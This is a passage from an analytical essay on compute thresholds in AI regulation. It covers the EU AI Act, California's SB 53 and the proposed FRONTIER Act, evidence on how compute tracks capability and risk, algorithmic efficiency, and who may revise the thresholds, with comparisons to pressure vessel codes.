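Even average ability can vary a great deal at the same level of compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that compute explained 32 per cent of the variation in the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. They estimate that ten times as much compute would raise a score of 50 per cent to about 69 per cent.

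In a comparison of models from the same major developer, adjusted for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile. Two models trained with identical compute could therefore score roughly 35 and 65 per cent. This 41-fold spread is much wider than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. By contrast, the stored energy of air tanks with the same pressure-volume product varies only about twofold across a hundredfold range of pressure.

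Compute is a better guide at the frontier, where Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of performance to it. That figure comes from breaking down the scores of individual top models, so it is not directly comparable with the 32 per cent, which explains differences across the whole sample. The frontier figure also depends on the choice of test. In the last period they studied, the top model was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained at very large scale.

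*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests into a single score. As in Kaplan's figures, GPT-4.5 came out below a reasoning model, scoring 2.09 against 2.29 for the smaller o3-mini. The combined score also predicted how long a task a model could complete, measured by the time a human would need, with an R² of 0.85. The median R² was 0.62 for the individual tests that had enough data. A combined score therefore seems to be the better guide to what models can do, and by that measure compute ranked these two models in the wrong order.

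### From ability to harm

Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models are generally riskier, because people can misuse them for more dangerous purposes and rely on them in more important settings. But they also say that risk depends heavily on context, including how many people want to do harm, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well society can withstand an attack. These factors don't change with the number of operations used in training.

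The danger also depends on the developer's choices. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives the example of two models trained with equal compute, only one of which has had safety training. Both fall on the same side of a compute threshold, although the one with safety training presents a much lower risk.

No study here quantifies this last link. A chain of imperfect proxies always loses some accuracy. In the simplest case, where each quantity affects only the next one, the correlations multiply, so three links with correlations of 0.9 give an overall correlation of about 0.73. The real correlations for the second and third links are probably lower. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

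### The argument over compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler still consider compute the best available first filter, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, so it can put security in place before the model is worth stealing. Companies that rent out chips can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data.

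Compute also rises with cost, so a compute threshold tends to exclude small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a model costs about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. Those figures look low, since Meta's reported chip-hours imply about twice as much at the same rental price. Even at their figures, an academic laboratory is unlikely to cross either threshold by accident.

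Hooker concludes that compute thresholds as governments have implemented them are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of Hooker's case rests on small models that outperform large ones. Between 2022 and 2024, the best average score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters on a public leaderboard rose from about 39 to 77 per cent. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

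These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute than they seem, because they use parameter counts. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon 180B was trained on only 3.5 trillion. By the rule of six, Llama used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Falcon was therefore 22 times as large but used only about five times as much compute. Llama still performed better with less compute, so Hooker's point holds, but less strongly.

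The Biden executive order set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological data. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold, and others came within a factor of ten, but Hooker sees no clear sign that these models were riskier than earlier ones. A developer could also have avoided the lower threshold by keeping biological data below half of the total. Hooker adds that a threshold for single models can miss a system that combines several fairly weak models.

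Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker pays too little attention to the purpose of thresholds, which they think is mainly to trigger notification and testing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends thresholds in a similar way. It regards the downside of requiring developers to register large models as practically negligible, and says that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments can evaluate AI risks well themselves.

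This reply works well for registration. It is less convincing for the EU AI Act, whose duties above 10^25 FLOP are more burdensome than filling in a form, though far less restrictive than a ban.

Another defence of compute thresholds is that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued this when GPT-4 was a current model, but McCandlish's disclosure about Anthropic's 2026 models makes it less safe to assume now.

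In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn suggest that a threshold could make models worse, because a developer might stop training just below it and release a model with more errors and biases than it would have had with more training. They give no example of this, and a developer competing at the frontier would have good commercial reasons not to do it. They also accept that the law needs a clear test, because a vague one would leave developers unsure whether they were covered.

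Hooker is largely right about how poorly compute tracks danger, and Heim and Koessler are right that a regulator has little other information before training starts. Both points are compatible with using compute as a filter, as long as the regulator can also examine models below the threshold.

### Post-training, distillation and inference compute

Heim and Koessler's paper and Hooker's both cite an estimate that techniques applied after training can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute would, usually at a small fraction of the cost. This weakens the link between training compute and danger because some models gain much more than others. If every model gained equally, compute would still rank them correctly and legislators could choose a lower threshold.

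DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, shows how large the gain can be. It began as DeepSeek-V3, which activates 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers to mathematics and programming problems.

DeepSeek reported that V3 scored 39 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems and R1 scored 80 per cent, about the same as OpenAI's o1. The company later said that the additional training for R1 took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as training V3. The EU counts this additional compute, but R1's total would still be far below the 10^25 threshold.

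DeepSeek distilled some of this ability into several much smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked answers. One had 7 billion parameters and started from a Qwen model trained with roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP. It scored 55 per cent on the same mathematics problems, compared with 9 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The two were about equal on graduate-level science questions, so the small model had gained far more in mathematics than in general knowledge. A regulator worried about one dangerous skill has reason to take such uneven models seriously.

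Inference compute further weakens the link between training compute and danger because it isn't counted in the training total. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways ability now depends on what happens after training. A model can reason for longer or try a problem many times, software can give it tools and a memory, and developers can compress it to run on ordinary computers. As a hypothetical example, an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately might need only 10^24 in one that uses more compute at inference.

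Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. Someone who asks a model for 1,000 ways into a computer system can run them all and see which one works, but finding the right one among 1,000 versions of a difficult laboratory procedure takes time and materials for each test. Inference compute may therefore weaken the threshold as a measure of danger more for hacking than for biological weapons.

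Ansari says the combined effect makes the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". That is fair if "determines" means that nothing else matters, but Mertens and colleagues' results suggest that compute still had a large effect, at least until early 2025. Erben and colleagues claim more cautiously that the correlation between compute and capability has weakened, which fits the evidence better.

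Ansari would keep training thresholds as a preliminary screen and add rules for inference. Of twenty possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, fifteen rely on technology that companies already use. None would be adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, and controls at a commercial provider do not affect people who run models on their own machines.

### Evidence of missed and harmless models

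Pressure and size are physical causes of the harm when a tank bursts. The energy released comes from the pressure still in the tank when the wall fails. The computation used to train an AI model, by contrast, is finished before anyone uses the model. It helped produce the model's abilities, but another developer may produce the same abilities with far less computation.

The difference matters most for exemptions. An engineer can calculate how much energy an exempt tank will release if it bursts, whoever built it, but nobody can calculate the most that a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP will be able to do. Even a small amount of energy can do serious harm, as the siphons show.

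Whether a compute threshold is in the right place is therefore a question for evidence, and there is more of it about ability than about harm:

| Possible error | What would show it | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold misses a dangerous model | a model below it shows a dangerous ability in tests, or contributes to serious harm | DeepSeek-R1 and many 2026 Claude models had advanced general abilities below 10^26; evidence of harm is scarce |
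| The threshold catches a harmless model | a model above it shows no dangerous ability after thorough testing | biology models above 10^23 with no clear extra risk; GPT-4 above 10^25 |

Anthropic's recent models could provide the strongest evidence that the American threshold of 10^26 operations misses dangerous models. If any of them was trained with less compute than that but needed the safeguards Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4, California's definition of a frontier model left out a model that Anthropic could not show to be safe without those safeguards.

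There is better evidence that the EU's threshold covers too many models. It covers GPT-4, which even Transformer's defence of compute thresholds describes as unable to design biological weapons. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects a median of 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028, and most of them will presumably be well behind the best. Successful rebuttals would also be useful evidence if the Commission published them.

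Official incident reports will probably underrepresent harm from exempt AI models, whose developers are not subject to the EU and California reporting duties for advanced models. Similarly, the National Board's figures probably leave out exempt tanks. Legislators could wrongly conclude from the lack of reports that exempt models are not dangerous.

A fairer study would sample models from both sides of the threshold and give them the same tests for dangerous abilities, with the same tools and amount of inference compute. Researchers could then count how many dangerous models fell below the threshold and how many harmless ones fell above it. Nobody appears to have published such a study for 10^25 or 10^26.

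## How each threshold goes out of date, and who may change it

The air in a 100-litre tank at 10 bar stores about 136 kilojoules, just as it did in the 1940s, when an ASME committee wanted to begin coverage at 60 psi-cubic feet. That limit would therefore exempt the same tanks today as it would have then. A fixed compute limit, however, goes out of date. It becomes too low as developers train larger models every year, and too high as they find ways to reach a given level of ability with less computation.

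### Too low and too high at once

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold, T, at the size of the largest training run in the world. Let g be the factor by which the largest runs grow each year, and a the factor by which the compute needed for a given ability falls each year. After t years:

largest run = T × g^t

compute needed for an ability that first took T = T ÷ a^t

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a page of statistics updated in November 2026, puts g at 5 for leading language models since 2020. In a summary of its research, Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent range of 4 to 6. If a threshold at first covers only the largest model, three years of fivefold annual growth bring the largest training run to 125 times the threshold (64 to 216 times across the range). The threshold then also covers models trained with less than a hundredth of the compute used for the largest.

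The value of a depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. Earlier analyses often assumed that the requirement falls threefold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article from February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. The choice makes an enormous difference within three years:

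| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Compute needed after three years for an ability that first took 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | bottom of Ho's range | 1.25 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | common earlier assumption | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | Ho's best guess | 10^22 |
| 50 times | top of Ho's range | 8 × 10^19 |

Ho's best guess is that the compute needed to match a model with the heaviest duties in the EU falls to 10^23 FLOP after two years. The European Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose at that level. After three years, a developer could match the same model and be presumed to have no duties.

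How a legislature should change a compute limit depends on which models it wants to cover. Over three years, it would have to raise a limit of 10^25 to 1.25 × 10^27 to keep covering only models near the frontier, or lower it to 10^22 to keep covering every model as capable as those that once needed 10^25. These limits differ by a factor of 125,000, so no single number can serve both aims for long.

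The EU's legal test compares a model with the most advanced ones, which is a reason to raise the compute threshold. There is also a reason to lower it under California's definition of catastrophic risk, because a model that could help kill 50 people is just as dangerous when better models exist.

Lowering the threshold soon becomes impractical, however. 10^22 FLOP takes about 7,000 chip-hours on the chips Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. At $2 an hour, that costs around $14,000, which a university group or a determined hobbyist could afford. The largest data centre on Epoch AI's list, in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million of these chips. If a developer could use all of it for one training run, the run would pass the EU's threshold in under five hours and the American one in less than two days.

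*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) proposes banning training above a compute limit and lowering the limit whenever a dangerous model becomes possible beneath it. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours halting the development of more advanced AI, and wants governments to keep the ability to halt it. Barnett expects the system to fail if a single consumer graphics chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model, and so would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. That would be far more intrusive than anything in the laws described here, but it follows if the aim is to keep dangerous models out of reach permanently, because each gain in efficiency reduces the compute needed to train one.

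Limits in dollars go out of date too. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP and $162 million of computing to train would cost less than $100 million to train about 15 months later. Both California's vetoed SB 1047 and the 2025 text of New York's RAISE Act would then have stopped covering it, although it would be just as capable.

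### How good the estimates are

The growth of training compute is fairly well documented, but it may slow. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Unless developers then used more chips to compensate, compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5, or about 46-fold over three years instead of 125-fold. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5 times a year, so the largest runs cannot keep growing fivefold a year indefinitely without taking an ever larger share of it.

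Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are much weaker. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year, while Barnett gives a range of 3 to 60 across several studies. Ho and colleagues looked for models that matched an earlier model's combined score with less compute. They found yearly reductions of 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10, but call the method quite unreliable because they had so few models to compare.

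The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of ability, the author finds the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it, then fits a line to show how fast that requirement fell. A weighted average of those lines gives 60 times a year, the median gives 16, and the author expects about 20. Because the estimate changes almost fourfold with the method of averaging, it is a poor basis for a legal formula.

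Ho describes several other problems. Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and tests soon become too easy to measure further progress. Statistical models often rely on the false assumption that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, a critic of one of Ho's papers, argues that correcting this could lower the estimated rate by as much as a factor of nine. Most estimates also leave out improvements from training after the main run, which would make the estimates too low.

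Comparing two OpenAI models avoids some of these difficulties. OpenAI trained its small open model gpt-oss-20b with about as much compute as GPT-3, but gpt-oss-20b does far better on the MMLU test. From the usual relationship between compute and MMLU scores, Ho calculates that efficiency improved two to five times a year. This is only one pair of models and one test, but it supports the view that efficiency improves several-fold a year, even if the best guess of ten is too high.

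Some algorithmic improvements also save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern language models with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token at a time. For very small models, trained with about 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements it tested together reduced the compute needed by a factor of about eight. Ho notes that extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a reduction by a factor of more than 20,000. Nearly all of that reduction comes from two such improvements, the switch to the transformer design and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

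If this is right, the average rate overstates how quickly advanced abilities spread to small developers, because the same techniques help small developers less. The evidence is limited because the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and the larger figures are extrapolations.

Ho thinks better data, including data generated by other models, explains much of the remaining progress. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of its training compute. That counts as a 33-fold gain in efficiency. The EU leaves out the original model's compute when it applies the 10^25 threshold, so a developer who distils gets the full benefit of such gains.

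### How many models a threshold would cover

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 forecast by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, compares fixed compute thresholds with a moving one that covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run to date.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10^25 | 165 models by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
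| Fixed at 10^26 | 81 models by the end of 2028 | 45 to 148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 to 16 new models a year | 6 to 35 a year |

The fixed thresholds count every model since the start, so the rows are not directly comparable. Over four years, the moving threshold would capture about 60 models. The more important difference is that a fixed threshold adds more models each year than the year before, while the moving one adds about the same number every year, which a regulator with a fixed staff could plan for.

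Kumar and Manning began with the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40 per cent of it to train models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in the following two years. They divided this training compute among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023. The biggest uncertainty is the share of the total that goes into the largest training run, and they allowed that share to vary widely.

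Their figures are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate. The database behind them contains only notable models, so it probably misses many smaller ones. It also includes models offered only in China, which the EU does not cover, and the figures leave out companies that modify someone else's model. Other projections are even less certain. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25.

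### The proposal to raise the EU's number

Erben and colleagues (2025) recommend raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that the current threshold covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the AI Office should spend its limited time on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

They acknowledge that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but give two reasons not to. The first is that a lower threshold would bring in many older models, which could strain the regulator's capacity. The second is that society adapts. A model that can find software flaws is less dangerous once defenders have used similar models to fix them, so the level of ability that deserves scrutiny may rise. This is plausible for hacking, but less so for biological weapons, because defenders can't fix people's vulnerabilities the way they fix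 software flaws.

For these reasons, Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort. They would rather the Commission use its power to designate individual models to cover efficient models that fall below the threshold. If the Commission does have to lower it, they suggest it might also need a cut-off date to exclude old models.

A single increase would soon be out of date. If the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, they become ten times as big in about 17 months, so by late 2026 a threshold of 10^26 would be roughly as far below the frontier as 10^25 was when the study came out. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, considering how many models it covers, how much recent models have improved and what is known about efficiency. Because training a model takes months, they also suggest that the regulator publish the range in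 which it expects to set future thresholds, so that developers can plan for changes that might take effect during a run.

They discuss tying the compute threshold automatically to the largest known training run, for example by setting it at a tenth of that run's compute. By Kumar and Manning's forecast, this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year, well within their target. But developers could not be sure of the threshold in advance, and a leading company could influence it by choosing what to disclose. The formula would also not account for gains in efficiency.

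The dependence on disclosure is already a serious problem. In July 2026 the largest run known to Epoch AI was still xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of that would be 5 × 10^25, between the European and American figures. But if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4's release, the true maximum is now nearly ten times higher. The threshold would then be about 5 × 10^26, and Grok 4 itself would be on the borderline.

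They tentatively prefer a permanent expert body that can reassess the threshold at any time. The body would develop expertise that an occasional committee would lack, and could react to a sudden breakthrough. Developers would have less certainty, but they could still plan if the body published the range it expected for the threshold.

Two of the study's premises look weaker now. It assumed that training compute was growing faster than efficiency, though it called the measurements highly uncertain. Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year while compute grows fivefold. The study also warned that compute thresholds would stop working if developers mainly improved existing models through later training that uses little compute, but it found no sign that this was happening.

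There are signs of it now. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a September 2025 analysis that found OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on later training of a smaller model. Another sign is Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. There is still a good case for using 10^26 to limit the AI Office's workload, but the case for using it to find the most capable models is now considerably weaker.

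### Who may change the number

The EU, California and the sponsors of the federal FRONTIER Act have each planned for their thresholds to go out of date, but they give the decision to different bodies:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | state legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology | an under secretary in the US Commerce Department |
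| Direction | up or down | up or down | up only |
| Timing | when necessary | advice due by 1 January 2027, then yearly | review at least every two years |
| Safeguard | Parliament or Council may object | new legislation needed | 180 days' notice |

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission must first consult experts from every member state, and Article 97 allows the European Parliament or the Council to block the change or revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. Chapter XI grants that power for five years from August 2024 and renews it automatically unless either institution objects.

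This is the most flexible of the three arrangements, and its main risk so far has been delay. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. But in April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a revision.

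The Commission's priorities for 2026 make raising the compute threshold riskier. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes an internal document that gave low priority to new rules on the criteria for designating models with systemic risk. A headline in *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the compute threshold among the higher priorities. The two tasks should be done together, because the case for raising the threshold depends on the Commission's ability to designate capable models that fall below it.

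In California, only the legislature can change the numbers. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the official schedule for these reports, listed none as filed as of August 2026. The public could submit comments until June.

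The statute requires the California Department of Technology to consider, among other things, thresholds in federal law and international standards, and the views of companies, academics and the open-source community. The department must also favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can check. These criteria favour training compute over test results. None of the listed considerations directly concerns how dangerous the covered models are, although the department must also look at recent evidence relevant to the law's purposes.

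The department's first report will be difficult to write. The definition is supposed to cover models "at the frontier", and the largest known run is already five times the threshold, which suggests raising it, but several of Anthropic's leading models were apparently below the threshold, a reason to lower it. Legislators can ignore the department's recommendation or change it under pressure from industry, as they did with the revenue limit. This process is slow, but it requires elected representatives to vote openly on any change in who is covered.

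Thresholds could change faster under the FRONTIER Act than under California's procedure, but they could only go up. The U.S. House text would let the under secretary raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, with the aim of covering only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. The under secretary would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, publish each decision with its reasons, and give 180 days' notice of an increase.

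The bill also requires the under secretary to take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. If the danger depends on a model's ability, these advances are a reason to lower the compute limit. Ho's best guess is that an ability that takes 10^26 operations at one review would take about 10^24 by the next. The under secretary could conclude that dangerous models were now below the limit and publish that conclusion, but only Congress could lower the limit.

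There is a reasonable argument for allowing only increases. An increase releases companies from duties, whereas a reduction imposes duties on companies that Congress had not covered, and Congress may want to decide that itself. The restriction also protects small developers from an overzealous regulator. The restriction would do less harm if the under secretary could designate individual models below the threshold, as the European Commission can, but the section on updating thresholds does not give that power.

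### Old editions of the vessel code

Pressure vessel laws also go out of date, but mostly in their technical content. ASME issues a new edition of its code every two years, with changes to permitted steels, welding methods and design formulas. In 1999, it reduced the Division 1 ratio of a steel's tensile strength to the stress a designer may allow from 4 to 3.5. For a common steel with a tensile strength of 70,000 psi, the permitted stress rose from 17,500 to 20,000 psi, so makers could build the same vessel with walls about an eighth thinner.

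A maker can use the thinner wall only where the law has adopted the edition that allows it. When a US federal agency incorporates a private standard into its regulations, it has to name a particular edition, and later editions have no force until the agency amends the rule. Some states, such as Rhode Island, also name an edition, and a state that has not updated its rules can require makers to use formulas that ASME has replaced.

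A state could avoid the delay by automatically adopting each new edition, but any change ASME made to its exemptions would then take effect in that state, which would give a private society part of the state's lawmaking power.

Federal rules are slow to adopt new editions of the code, so Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has compared older editions with newer ones to establish whether a vessel built to the newer rules is at least as safe as one built to the edition named in the regulation. This can't be judged from any one change, since a thinner wall may be just as safe if the steel is tougher and the inspection better. If the comparison shows that the two are equivalent, a regulator has grounds to accept modern vessels before the regulation is updated.

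A state that is several editions behind on the pressure vessel code covers much the same vessels as one that is current, because the six-inch exemption is so old that both use the same limit. In AI laws, the duties, such as assessing risks and reporting incidents, are general enough to survive changes in how developers train models. But the compute thresholds that determine who has those duties need frequent review.

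An AI regulator would therefore need technical studies of the threshold. Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could fund experiments that remove one improvement at a time from a model's training and measure how much more compute it then needs. They also warn that such experiments are prohibitively expensive for the largest models. A measurement of what 10^26 FLOP can achieve might also be out of date within a year, whereas a comparison of two editions of the vessel code stays valid for as long as anyone uses them.
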